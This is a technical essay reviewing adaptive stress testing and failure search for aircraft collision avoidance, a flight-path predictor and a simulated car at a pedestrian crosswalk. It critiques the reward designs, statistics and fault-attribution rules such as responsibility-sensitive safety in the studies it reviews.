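*LIBERO-MAX (2026)*, a benchmark for robot-control policies, tests fourteen policies on the same 8,000 pairs of cases. Each pair has one case with an unexpected change during the task and one without. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes, compares the results. Applying that test to optimised paths would give a precise-looking result with little meaning, because the search chose those paths for their different outcomes.

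Direct simulation does measure rates. ACAS X had 20% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS on a set of six million encounters, 17% fewer on one of 75 million, and 54% fewer on a much more dangerous set of 100,000. But these figures don't reveal how often ACAS X fails where TCAS succeeds. Encounters that both systems fail cancel out in the comparison, so:

P(ACAS X fails) − P(TCAS fails) = P(only ACAS X fails) − P(only TCAS fails)

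If every encounter in the set of six million counts equally, ACAS X had about 260 fewer near collisions than TCAS, roughly 1,040 against 1,300. ACAS X could have prevented 260 and caused none, or prevented 760 and caused 500, and a regulator might view those two cases very differently. The differential search shows that ACAS X does cause some near collisions, at least in simulation, and provides examples to study.

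A tester could estimate the number itself by replaying those 1,040 or so encounters with TCAS, which would take very little computing compared with the original six million. Lee and colleagues describe random replay as very inefficient, which is true when a tester has no earlier results to start from. Their published timing comparison with direct simulation covers only the single-system search, so it does not show how much time the differential search saves.

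The path densities don't measure relative risk well either. The most likely ACAS X failure described, the one with the turning and climbing aircraft, has a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 32,000 times that of the most likely TCAS example. Yet ACAS X is the safer system overall. As in the single-system tests, the densities don't account for how unlikely the starting position was.

Flight tests can't settle the question either. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems (2025)*, developers fly only a few scripted encounters, in which the aircraft can always keep a safe distance. ACAS Xa also went through a nine-month operational evaluation in flights across the United States, which provided useful evidence about alerts and pilots' reactions in normal traffic but is unlikely to have included a fast vertical crossing like the one above.

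### Testing a new version against the old one

The same search suits regression testing, which checks whether a software change has broken something that used to work. The old version is the baseline, and the search looks for failures that occur only in the new one. Engineers would still need an ordinary stress test, because a differential search discards even serious failures if both versions share them. Lee and colleagues compared two separate designs in both of their searches, not two versions of the same design.

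Self-driving software changes frequently, and it is often unclear what counts as a failure short of a crash. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines comparing software versions with metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs change as they should when inputs change. A tester who doesn't know the value of sin(0.7) can still check that a program gives the same answer for 0.7 and 0.7 + 2π. For a car, the rule might be that adding a pedestrian ahead should make it slow down.

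CoCoMagic measures how badly two versions of a system each break a rule and searches for scenes where the difference is largest. The tests used the original and a retrained version of InterFuser, a driving system that runs in the CARLA simulator. One scene had a pedestrian on a crosswalk, with the weather changed from clear to rain. The original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian.

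With about 500 simulations per search, the average difference was 1.55 for CoCoMagic, 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves test cases by combining and altering the best ones. The genetic algorithm sometimes found more cases when Yousefizadeh and colleagues counted only those that were very unlike one another. Their score ignores the sign of the difference, so engineers have to separate improvements from regressions afterwards. The reward used for ACAS X directs the search toward one or the other.

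CoCoMagic also has no disturbance model. It penalises scenes that differ too much from about 800 recorded while InterFuser was driving in the simulator. Starting the search from recorded scenes and applying the penalty brought the test cases 47% closer to the recordings, but reduced the number of distinct cases by 34% and their average severity by 35%. Closeness to a recorded scene suggests that a case is plausible, but doesn't indicate how often it would occur.

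Reordering existing tests takes less computation. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) studies wireless software updates to cars, using 224 simulated tests that take 59 hours to run. All the tests passed before the updates. The paper's tool, CRISP, ranks the tests by their robustness before the update and first runs those that came closest to failing. Across five updates, selecting tests this way saved 3.3 hours on average and caught 78.8% of the tests that failed after the update.

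Missing one failing test in five is a lot to give up to save three hours of computing. The ranking assumes that an update leaves the close calls roughly where they were, and Bombarda and colleagues found that it works best for small, incremental changes. An update that creates a new weakness could fail a test that the old version passed comfortably. Searching both versions together could find that weakness, but it would take many more simulations.

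Engineers can also build regression tests from failures they have already found. *Bug2Scenario (2026)* describes a way to turn one driving failure into a family of variants with the same underlying cause. Rerunning the family after an update shows whether the update removed the cause or only fixed the original example. This method would suit the three-aircraft coordination fault in ACAS X, since the aircraft could approach one another in many ways and still receive the same circular set of instructions.

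Other recent methods look for shared failures instead. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning (2025)* describes a way to choose test cases that a large share of a group of trained policies fail, on the grounds that such cases are hard for any policy. A differential search would discard many of these cases.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, pair a target system that is hard to test with an easier stand-in, such as a simpler simulator. The stand-in's failures often do not occur in the target, so the method uses a limited number of tests on both to learn where they agree. It found up to twice as many failures of the target as random sampling and other adaptive methods. A tester with a slow, detailed simulator could use the same approach to choose which differences between two software versions to rerun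 in it.

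## Inconsistent flight paths in a flight management system

ACAS X and TCAS react to an encounter as it develops, so a tester can disturb them second by second. Some other aviation software takes all its input at once and returns a single answer. In 2020, Moss and colleagues from Stanford, NASA and GE modified adaptive stress testing to work on one such program, the flight-path predictor in a commercial flight management system then in development.

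### What the predictor computes

A flight management system is the onboard computer that plans an airliner's route and guides the autopilot along it. It takes a flight plan, which lists an origin, a destination and waypoints (positions to fly over or past). The system's trajectory predictor turns the plan into a detailed path, accounting for winds, the aircraft's weight and a "cost index" that balances fuel against arrival time. Another part of the system then steers along that path.

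Seen from above, the predicted path consists of straight segments and circular arcs. The length of each arc should equal its radius multiplied by the angle it turns through, in radians. For example, an arc with a radius of 5 nautical miles and a turn of 60 degrees should be about 5.2 nautical miles long. If the software gives a length of 8.2 nautical miles, its path is inconsistent, and a tester can detect this without knowing the correct path. Moss and colleagues counted a difference of more than 10 feet between the two lengths as a failure.

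The paper's printed formula for the angle is wrong for most turns. For a 30-degree left turn, from a bearing of 60 degrees to 30 degrees, it gives 330 degrees. The test code must have calculated the angle differently, because otherwise nearly every flight plan would have failed, and very few of the random ones did.

Moss's master's thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), describes three other checks: a kink where a straight segment meets a turn, a gap of more than 10 feet between consecutive pieces of the path, and a difference in course of more than one degree between them. Moss found all three inadequate and kept the arc-length check.

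### How likely is a flight plan?

In most uses of the method, the disturbances are noise that arrives over time. In 2019, for example, Lee, Puig-Navarro and colleagues tested a trajectory planner on a simulated aircraft with sensor noise. Moss and colleagues had only the predictor, with no aircraft to disturb, so they made the flight plan itself the disturbance. Their simulator starts at San Francisco and draws up to twelve waypoints on the way to Los Angeles, each from four independent normal distributions:

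| Drawn for each waypoint | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the previous waypoint | 180° (south) | 45° |
| Distance from the previous waypoint | 50 nautical miles | 30 nautical miles |
| Wind direction | −88.5° | 39.5° |
| Wind speed | 66.8 knots | 24.4 knots |

An expert chose the direction and distance figures, and the wind figures came from weather records. A full flight plan contains 48 numbers.

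This model gives "likely" a precise meaning, but it describes the simulator's flight plans, not an airline's. Twelve legs of 50 nautical miles make a route of 600 nautical miles between airports less than 300 apart. The published example failure is over the Pacific, more than 100 nautical miles west of San Francisco. The model also draws the wind at each waypoint independently, although winds 50 nautical miles apart are usually similar, and about one in 21 of its distances is negative. The ranking by likelihood can still separate odd flight plans from very odd ones, but it gives little indication of how often a pilot would meet a given failure.

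### One score at the end

The predictor is deterministic and works on complete flight plans. A tester could use it in the usual step-by-step scheme by running it on the first waypoint, then on the first two, and so on, but Moss and colleagues thought this would take too much computation. A flight plan with twelve waypoints would need twelve runs of the predictor instead of one.

They let the solver choose a random seed for each waypoint, as Lee and colleagues did for each second of an encounter. The simulator draws the waypoint and wind from that seed and stores them. Only when the plan is complete does the predictor run, and the solver then receives its whole reward:

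- Before the end, the reward is zero.
- If the plan is harmless, the reward is log p − d, where p is the likelihood of the plan and d the miss distance.
- If the plan causes a failure, the reward is 100 × (log p − d).

Moving the score to the end does not by itself hurt tree search. The algorithm compares seeds that share the same earlier waypoints, so the log-likelihood of those waypoints adds the same constant to every score. The change would hurt a neural-network solver more if it learns from each step's reward, because it would have to determine which of twelve choices led to the final score.

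The tree search needed three changes. The system under test runs only after the random rollout has filled in the remaining waypoints, not each time the tree is extended. Each seed leads to exactly one next state, which the solver stores and reuses. Halfway through each rollout, the solver inserts the best seed it has found so far instead of a random one. A seed fixes a waypoint's position relative to the previous one, so a seed that produces a very short leg will do so anywhere in the plan. If short legs cause failures, this step copies a short leg from one plan into others.

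The new reward also depends on how severe a failure is. The miss distance is 100 × log(10 feet / e), where e is the largest arc-length error in the plan, so it goes below zero when a plan fails and keeps falling as the error grows. Moss and colleagues wanted the search to favour severe failures as well as likely ones, but in practice severity far outweighs likelihood. An error of 159 nautical miles scores about 400 points more than one of 3, so the search would favour the larger error even if its flight plan were 10¹⁷² times less likely.

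Multiplying by 100 is also risky because it raises the score only when log p − d is positive. With angles in degrees, a typical random plan has a log-likelihood of about −237. An error of 20 feet scores about −16,800, while a typical harmless plan scores about −650. By this arithmetic, an error has to reach roughly 100 feet, ten times the threshold, before it outscores a typical harmless plan. Adding a fixed bonus instead would have avoided this. The flaw did little harm here because most of the failures were very large.

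### The comparison over 5,000 runs

Moss and colleagues compared four methods, giving each 5,000 runs of the predictor. The first drew routes from a database of published procedures, as the developers already did to look for failures. The second was direct Monte Carlo simulation, the third was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits its sampling distribution to the best runs, and the fourth was tree search. The errors below come from converting the reported miss distances back into lengths, assuming the logarithms are natural.

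| Method | Failures | Run of first failure | Largest arc-length error | Likelihood of failures, relative to Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database routes | 0 | none | 2 inches | none |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 | 130 nautical miles | 1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | 79 nautical miles | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 | 159 nautical miles | 13.1 |

The paper defines the last column as a ratio of log-likelihoods, but such a ratio could not be near 10⁻¹⁶¹. The numbers make sense only as ratios of the likelihoods themselves.

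Tree search produces failures faster than random plans do, with 88% of its runs failing against 0.1%. Its 4,394 failures are not all different problems, and Moss and colleagues say that some may differ only slightly. This results from the search settings. After 5,000 runs the tree holds only about 130 choices for the first waypoint, and the exploration bonus for a neglected choice is at most about 29 points, while a severe failure scores tens of thousands. Once the search has found a severe failure, it will keep returning to the same first waypoint.

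The failures from tree search were on average 13 times as likely as a typical random failure, but this gain is smaller than it looks. As with the drone, a typical failure includes ordinary variation unrelated to its cause, which over 48 numbers lowers the log-likelihood by about 24 points. If one near-zero leg and a modest turn are enough to cause a failure, the most likely failure needs only one unusual number, which lowers the log-likelihood by only about 1.4 points. That failure would be some 10¹⁰ times as likely as a typical random one. The best failures from tree search may have been much more likely than their average, but the average suggests that the search mostly made the errors larger.

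The cross-entropy result reflects this set-up more than the method. Moss and colleagues started its sampling distribution at a mean leg of one nautical mile to encourage close waypoints, but it still settled in a poor region, where its average run was further from failure than a random one. They attribute the tiny likelihoods to importance weighting, but short legs alone would lower the likelihood by a factor of only about 10⁷. To reach 10⁻¹⁶¹, the fitted distribution would have to put, for example, one of the four numbers nearly eight standard deviations from its mean at every waypoint.

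Moss's thesis develops versions of the cross-entropy method that are less prone to this kind of premature convergence because they fit a fast statistical model to every run. On an artificial test function with a badly placed starting point, the standard method finished 139 units from the optimum on average, and the new version finished 18 units away. The thesis's flight-path comparison uses the standard method.

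Each method also ran with only one starting seed, and the paper does not report how sensitive the results are to the settings. The gap between 4,394 failures and 5 would remain with a different seed, but the order in which the methods found their first failures might change. At one failure per thousand random plans, the chance of finding one within 128 runs is about 12%, so Monte Carlo was rather lucky to find one that early.

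### What the developers received

Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. A normal distribution practically never produces a distance of exactly zero, so the duplicates probably come from rounding or from the way the simulator handles negative distances. According to the thesis, whether duplicates cause a failure depends partly on the neighbouring waypoints.

Tree search alone also found failures with waypoints that were close but not identical. In the published example, two waypoints lie about 486 feet apart and the predicted arc runs some 3 nautical miles past its intended end. These failures are more useful to an engineer because a simple check for repeated waypoints would not catch them. By the figures in the table of distributions, roughly one random plan in 160 has two consecutive waypoints within 486 feet, but only one plan in a thousand failed, so most close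 pairs must be harmless.

The developers received a set of these failures as input files they could replay exactly. Moss wrote in 2021 that the developers were using the method for confidence testing during development, alongside the requirements-based tests needed for certification. Neither account describes a specific software fix that resulted.

The study could not show that any of the failures would endanger a flight. The rest of the flight management system might reject or smooth out a faulty arc, and the crew might notice it. Moss and colleagues say that finding out would require replaying each case on the full system, including the aircraft's dynamics, guidance and control feedback. The largest error on the database routes was two inches, far from a failure, which suggests that ordinary published routes avoid the problem. But finding no failures in 5,000 samples only puts the rate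 below about one in 1,700.

### Does treating it as a sequence still help?

The predictor gives no feedback between waypoints, so the tester imposes the sequence. An ordinary optimiser could instead choose all 48 numbers at once. Corso and colleagues note that such an optimiser's search space grows exponentially with the length of the run. They expect step-by-step methods to do better when the simulator's state is available and helps in finding failures. Here the state is only the list of seeds chosen so far, which contains no information about the predictor.

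The remaining option is to keep a good beginning and vary the rest. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues, 2018) explains when this is safe for an input built in stages. If the better of two openings stays better whatever follows, a search can fix the first stage before moving on to the second. With ten options at each of twelve stages, it then has 120 candidates to try instead of 10¹². In experiments on a simulated gearbox, staging raised the number of successes by the optimizer CMA-ES from 0 to 11 out of 20 when the task was to hold the car's speed in a narrow band, but lowered it from 20 to 15 when the task was to exceed a speed limit.

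Flight plans meet part of this condition. The score depends on the largest error anywhere on the route, so later waypoints can't repair a faulty arc unless they change that arc. A failing opening therefore tends to keep failing as waypoints are added, which helps explain the 88%. Before the first failure, the condition helps little, because a harmless opening gives almost no sign of whether it is close to failing. Errors are typically a couple of inches, then jump suddenly to miles. Moss and colleagues describe the miss distance as a noisy measure of how near a failure is, and in the early runs their tree search behaved much like random simulation.

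Tree search can help even when only complete runs receive a score. Zhang and colleagues used it to direct a hill-climbing optimiser, CMA-ES, and on two hard gearbox requirements it raised the number of successes in 10 searches from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 9. The successful searches took four to five times as long. On a requirement that CMA-ES already violated every time, the tree only slowed it down, and on one fuel-control requirement, random inputs did better than CMA-ES with or without the tree. Each branch of their tree covered a region of similar inputs, an advantage the flight-plan search lacked because neighbouring seeds have nothing in common.

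The flight-plan experiments lack a comparison between tree search and a simple optimiser that changes one waypoint at a time. Such an optimiser would also preserve a failing pair of waypoints while it varied the others. If it matched tree search over 5,000 runs using the same score, then building the plan as a sequence would be convenient but would not explain the gain. I expect the simple optimiser would come close.

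Moss later dropped the sequence of inputs for a system that didn't naturally have one. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* tests a neural network that detects runways in camera images, and the search varies only two numbers, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. The time needed to fit the statistical model that guides this search grows as the cube of the number of runs. Researchers have meanwhile applied tree search to other inputs that are not noise over time. According to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), they have combined it with adaptive stress testing to search for changes to the prompts of language models that act as planners, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2.

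## A car approaching a pedestrian crosswalk

In 2018 Koren and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing from aircraft to cars, using a deliberately simple scene with one car, one or two pedestrians, a two-lane neighbourhood road and no other traffic. The flight-path predictor had given the solver no feedback until a route was complete, but the car reacts at every step, so the solver can respond to what the car does. The study also introduced a neural-network solver and compared it with tree search. Both solvers found crashes, but the pedestrian was at fault in many of them.

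### The car and the pedestrians

The system under test is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that drove the car in the truck scene, where it crashed in 40% of random runs. The formula normally keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, but Koren and colleagues made it treat the closest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. Someone crossing a road has almost no speed along it, so the car slows as if for a stationary vehicle and stops at the crosswalk. With nobody in the road, it drives at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second). It ignores anyone who has not stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues said this was unsafe, but a car with a known flaw suited their purpose, which was to test the search.

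At each step the solver sets six numbers per pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for the errors in the car's readings of position and velocity. Each number comes from its own normal distribution with a mean of zero. A pedestrian's most likely motion is therefore a straight line at a constant speed, whatever the car does. A tracker smooths the noisy readings before the car acts on them.

There were three starting positions:

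1. One pedestrian starts 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second.
2. One pedestrian does the same from 4 metres away.
3. The pedestrian from scenario 1 has company: a second one starts 5 metres away on the far side and walks the other way.

The car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk and, without braking, reaches it after 3.1 seconds. In scenario 1, the undisturbed pedestrian is by then 2.4 metres past the centre of the lane and out of the car's way. In scenario 2, the two extra metres leave the pedestrian only 0.4 metres past the centre, directly in front of the car. If the lane is 3.7 metres wide, this pedestrian stepped off the kerb when the car was about 18 metres away, and stopping from there requires firm braking at 3.5 metres per second squared. A car that detected the pedestrian on the kerb and braked from the start could have stopped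 at half that rate.

(The walking speed is uncertain. Koren and colleagues list it as 1.4 metres per second but also give 1.5 in their text, and in a 2020 description of the same scene Koren and colleagues put it at 1. At that speed, the pedestrian in scenario 2 would be only just reaching the side of the car.)

### A neural network as the solver

The new solver used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. The network takes the position and velocity of each pedestrian relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the solver draws the next disturbances. The solver also learns the distribution's spread, which is the same in every state.

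Training repeats three steps. The solver first runs the simulator with the current network and collects a batch of 4,000 time steps, which is at least 40 runs. It then estimates each disturbance's advantage, which is how much better the run turned out than the average run from the same state. If runs from some state score −60 on average and one in which the pedestrian slows down scores −40, slowing down has an advantage of about 20. Finally, the solver adjusts the network's weights to make disturbances with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. This is called a policy gradient method because the adjustment follows the gradient, or slope, of the average return.

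The size of each update needs a limit because the batch was collected with the old network and gives little information about one that behaves very differently. One oversized update can also ruin the policy, which then generates the next batch. Koren and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, which caps the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the old and new distributions. They set the step size to 0.1. If that is the cap on the divergence, as is usual, an update can move the mean of a single disturbance by at most 0.45 standard deviations while its spread stays the same.

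The network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, which a tree search over seeds cannot do. The tester can also reuse the trained network by sampling from it to produce more failures.

### Comparing the two solvers

Koren and colleagues counted the calls each solver made to the simulator's *Step* function, and scored the path that each one returned.

| Scenario | Calls, tree search | Calls, deep learning | Deep learning's share | Score, tree search | Same path, sensor noise set to zero | Score, deep learning |
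|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | 0.8 million | 0.16% | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| 2 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | 43% | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1.61 billion | 1 million | 0.06% | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Deep learning needed less than 1% of the calls in scenarios 1 and 3 but 43% in scenario 2, although the paper reports less than 1% for every scenario.

The reported tree-search counts are also 100 times what an average search used. Koren and colleagues ran the search 100 times, averaged the number of calls before it first found a collision with a pedestrian, and multiplied by 100 to estimate the work a tester must do before trusting the results. They describe no such multiplication for deep learning. One tree search therefore needed about 4.9 million calls in scenario 1, 18,500 in scenario 2 and 16 million in scenario 3. Compared with a single tree search, deep learning needed about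 one-sixth as many calls in scenario 1 and one-sixteenth as many in scenario 3, but 43 times as many in scenario 2.

Whether multiplying by 100 is fair depends on what the tester needs. A tester who needs only one crash to study can stop at the first, but finding the most likely crash may require repeating the search, because its results vary. A neural network's results can also vary between seeds. The counts also stop at different points. The tree search count ends at the first collision, before the search settles on the path it returns, while the deep learning count covers training up to a settled solution.

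Scenario 2 was easy because the pedestrian gets hit even without disturbances. At up to 100 steps per run, 18,500 calls is about 185 runs or somewhat more, and runs early in a tree search are close to random. Plain random simulation would probably have found this crash about as quickly, but Koren and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

A later replication shows why a random baseline is important. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated an experiment in which reinforcement learning had outperformed random testing at making a simulated self-driving car violate its requirements. Neither method used a disturbance model, so any violation counted. They found that a software setting had switched off the simulator's collision sensors for the random tests. With the sensors on, random testing found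 6.2 violations per four-hour session on a straight route, and reinforcement learning found 6.15. The two methods were also indistinguishable on the routes with turns.

One cause was that the learner stored what it learned in a table with a row for every exact combination of 19 measurements, so it almost never met the same state twice. Giamattei and colleagues then gave a neural network one goal, a collision with the vehicle in front. The network found about twice as many collisions as random testing on two routes, but fewer on the third. Because it was rewarded for closing the distance, it had learned to steer the other vehicle near the car without hitting it. The crosswalk reward has a similar distance term, but it applies only at the end of a run.

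### One seed for every disturbance

Deep learning found more likely collision paths than tree search in all three scenarios. In scenarios 1 and 2, most of the difference came from sensor noise. The collisions depended mainly on how the pedestrian moved, so the most likely path should have almost no noise, but tree search could not eliminate it.

This happens because tree search picks one seed per step, which fixes all six numbers, or all twelve with two pedestrians. A seed that makes the pedestrian turn at the right moment also sets four sensor errors at random, and the solver cannot keep the turn and discard the errors. The chance that one seed puts all six numbers within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero is about one in four million. The neural network sets the mean of each disturbance separately, so it can learn to keep the sensor errors small.

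The effect adds up over a run. A step of random disturbances scores about −1.2 on average, so about 32 of them would total −38, the score of tree search's path in scenario 2. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a car that never brakes reaches the crosswalk in 31 steps. Tree search's path would then be no more likely than an ordinary random run of the same length.

In scenario 3 the single seed also controlled both pedestrians, so tree search could not change one's motion without changing the other's. The car hit the second pedestrian, so the first should have walked on almost undisturbed. Instead, tree search had the first pedestrian hold course for a while and then speed up sharply towards the far kerb. With deep learning, the first pedestrian turned slightly at the start and then kept a steady course. Removing the sensor noise still leaves tree search at −104 against −52 for deep learning,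 a much wider gap than in scenario 1.

A tester could avoid the coupling by giving each disturbance its own seed or by letting tree search choose the disturbances directly. The result of the comparison therefore depends as much on how Koren and colleagues connected tree search to the simulator as on tree search itself.

### Whose fault was the crash?

Koren and colleagues judged that the pedestrian was to blame in scenarios 1 and 3. In scenario 1, tree search made the pedestrian almost stop in the road and then turn sharply into the car, which is of little use to an engineer. Only scenario 2 exposed a flaw in the car, and the clear remedy is for the car to look for pedestrians beyond the kerb.

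Ranking failures by likelihood was supposed to push crashes in which the pedestrian walks into the car down the list, but it did not here. Any collision counted as a failure. The pedestrian model did not take the car into account, so walking into it was no less likely than any other change of course of the same size. The reward also used a substitute for likelihood that gave a single violent movement only a small penalty.

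In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran the standard search on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, and counted any approach closer than half a metre as a failure. In all 25 failures the search found, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car.

Koren and colleagues had suggested the remedy of narrowing the failure event to collisions for which the car was responsible. That requires a definition of responsibility precise enough for a program to apply.

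### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Corso and colleagues took their definition from responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, the mathematical rules for reasonable care that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. The rules begin with a minimum safe distance. For two cars driving in the same direction it is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case. The front car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking the rear driver has to expect. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react and may speed up at a rate a in the meantime, then brakes at b or harder. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

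Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that if the rear car brakes as required whenever the gap falls below d, it never hits the front car. The cars start at a safe distance, and each time the gap becomes too short, the required braking either restores a safe gap or stops the rear car without a collision. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Setting B very high avoids that, but at the extreme every car would have to treat the one ahead as a stationary obstacle, and traffic could not flow.

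There is a similar safe distance sideways, which depends on how fast two road users are closing in on each other across the road. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. The one that became too short last decides what each party must do:

- If the distance along the road was last, the car must brake at b or harder once its response time has passed, until the distance is safe again.
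- If the sideways distance was last, each party must stop moving towards the other. A car driving straight ahead already complies and does not have to brake.

If a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, the pedestrian is responsible, because the car was already close along the road and the sideways distance became unsafe last. If the pedestrian was in the lane first and the car drove up to them, the distance along the road became unsafe last, and the car should have braked.

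### Counting only the crashes the car should have avoided

With these rules, a program can label every step of a run as proper or improper driving. Corso and colleagues redefined the failure event as a collision in which the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold the tester chooses. In the penalty for harmless runs, they replaced the distance between car and pedestrian with the share of improper steps, because they expected runs with more improper driving to be closer to a collision.

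The printed formula has the wrong sign for steering the search towards improper driving. It subtracts 1,000 times the share of improper steps, so a harmless run scores −10,500 if half its steps are improper and −10,000 if the driving is perfect. The search would therefore favour good driving. Even with the sign corrected, the share would give the search little guidance early on. Corso and colleagues note that driving counts as improper only when a collision is already imminent, so most early runs would score the same.

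One deep reinforcement learning solver trained on the single-pedestrian scene with the standard reward, and another trained on it with the new reward. The comparison covers the collisions among 1,000 disturbance sequences drawn from each solver. With the standard reward, the most common type of crash by far was one in which the car was not at fault. With the new reward, the car drove improperly in every crash, and in most of them it did so for more than 25% of the run.

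In one crash found with the standard reward, a pedestrian walks into the side of the car, which is driving properly, having slowed down and kept straight. In another, found with the new reward, sensor noise misleads the car and it never stops for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it, which gives an engineer a problem to fix.

Corso and colleagues did not report how many of the 1,000 sequences crashed, or how likely the crashes were under either reward. Narrowing the failure event can only lower the likelihood of the most likely failure, and a tester would want to know by how much. In their description, the solver also draws sensor errors between 0 and 1. Because the errors are never negative, a pedestrian could appear farther along the road than they really were, but never nearer.

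### How much the parameters decide

Corso and colleagues set the required braking b to 0.7 g, or 6.9 metres per second squared, and the response time to zero, because their simulated car reacts without delay. At 11.2 metres per second, the safe distance to someone crossing the road is 9.1 metres. A car that starts 35 metres away and never brakes is inside that distance for the last 26% of its approach. This is close to the 25% in their results, which suggests that the car hardly braked in a typical crash under the new reward.

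The share therefore depends on where the run starts. If the car started 70 metres away, the same crash would have an improper share of 13%, so a threshold of 20% would accept the crash with the original start and reject it with the longer one. Counting seconds of improper driving before the impact would avoid this.

The braking value b also matters. Lowering it from 0.7 g to 0.4 g, a gentler stop, raises the safe distance to 16 metres and the improper share to 46%. Because 0.7 g is also the hardest braking that Corso and colleagues allow a vehicle, a car that brakes less hard than that is at fault, but only once it needs full braking to stop in time.

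The response time can change whether the car is at fault. Suppose a pedestrian walks into the car's lane at half a metre per second and is hit by the front corner of a car that never brakes. With a response time of zero, the distance along the road becomes unsafe 0.8 seconds before the impact and the sideways distance 0.5 seconds before. Because the sideways distance became unsafe last, the car did nothing wrong. With a response time of half a second, the sideways distance becomes unsafe 3.5 seconds before the impact and the distance along the road 1.4 seconds before. The distance along the road now becomes unsafe last, so the car should have braked and the crash is its fault. Corso and colleagues warn that industrial users should choose these values with care.

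Their selection of rules is also incomplete for a crosswalk, because it covers the safe distances but leaves out right of way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have separate rules for pedestrians, who have priority on a typical residential street. At a zebra crossing with a traffic light, the light determines who has priority. They also require drivers to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if they can do so without causing another. Under the reduced rules, a car can drive at full speed towards a pedestrian on a crosswalk until it is 9.1 metres away and still count as careful.

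A 2022 IEEE standard has since addressed part of the problem by listing the minimum assumptions a safety model should make about other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) states that these assumptions cover pedestrians and cyclists and take the form of limits on movement. A recommended practice from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose and check their values, so testers can now cite a procedure, but they still have to choose the values.

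### Would a better driver have avoided it?

A tester can also replay a crash with a different driver to see whether it was avoidable. Calò, Arcaini and Ali, in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for a collision together with an alternative configuration of the driving system that avoids it. Searching for both at once worked better than finding the collision first, because a collision found first could be too severe for any alternative configuration to avoid.

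*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the other vehicle's movements fixed and replaces the tested car with a reference driver that brakes as a careful, competent person would. The crash counts against the tested car only if the reference driver avoids it. The idea comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. In tests on urban driving data, 88.7% of crashes counted under the main reference driver, 79.7% under a Japanese one and 97.1% under RSS. All three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none of them avoided 2.2%. For two earlier methods that only look for collisions, 7.3% and 44.8% of crashes counted under the main reference driver.

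This test directly addresses what an engineer wants to know, and it needs no threshold on improper steps. But its results vary by 17 percentage points depending on the choice of reference driver. Xiao and colleagues tested only vehicles, using reference drivers that can brake but not steer, and they expect pedestrians to need different rules.

A simpler check looks only at the last two seconds before a collision. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) defines a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in that window, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop, which is about 11 metres at 11.2 metres per second. The definition is generous, since 5 metres of free space does not guarantee that a car can move into it in time, and the paper calls the result weak evidence. *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*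 (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions, so that different systems can face the same test.

Discarding every crash that someone else started would go too far, because a good driver often avoids hitting a pedestrian who carelessly steps out, even though the pedestrian is at fault. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, tests for these cases. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes scenarios in which another road user creates the conflict and the car has to take urgent evasive action. For an engineer, it is usually more useful to know whether the car could have avoided the crash than who was to blame, which is what the rules used by Corso and colleagues determine.

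### Pedestrians who notice the car

The search found so many reckless pedestrians partly because the disturbance model made recklessness likely, and changing the failure event does not correct that model. Koren and colleagues acknowledged that real pedestrians' behaviour depends on where the car is and whether they are paying attention, and left a better model to future work.

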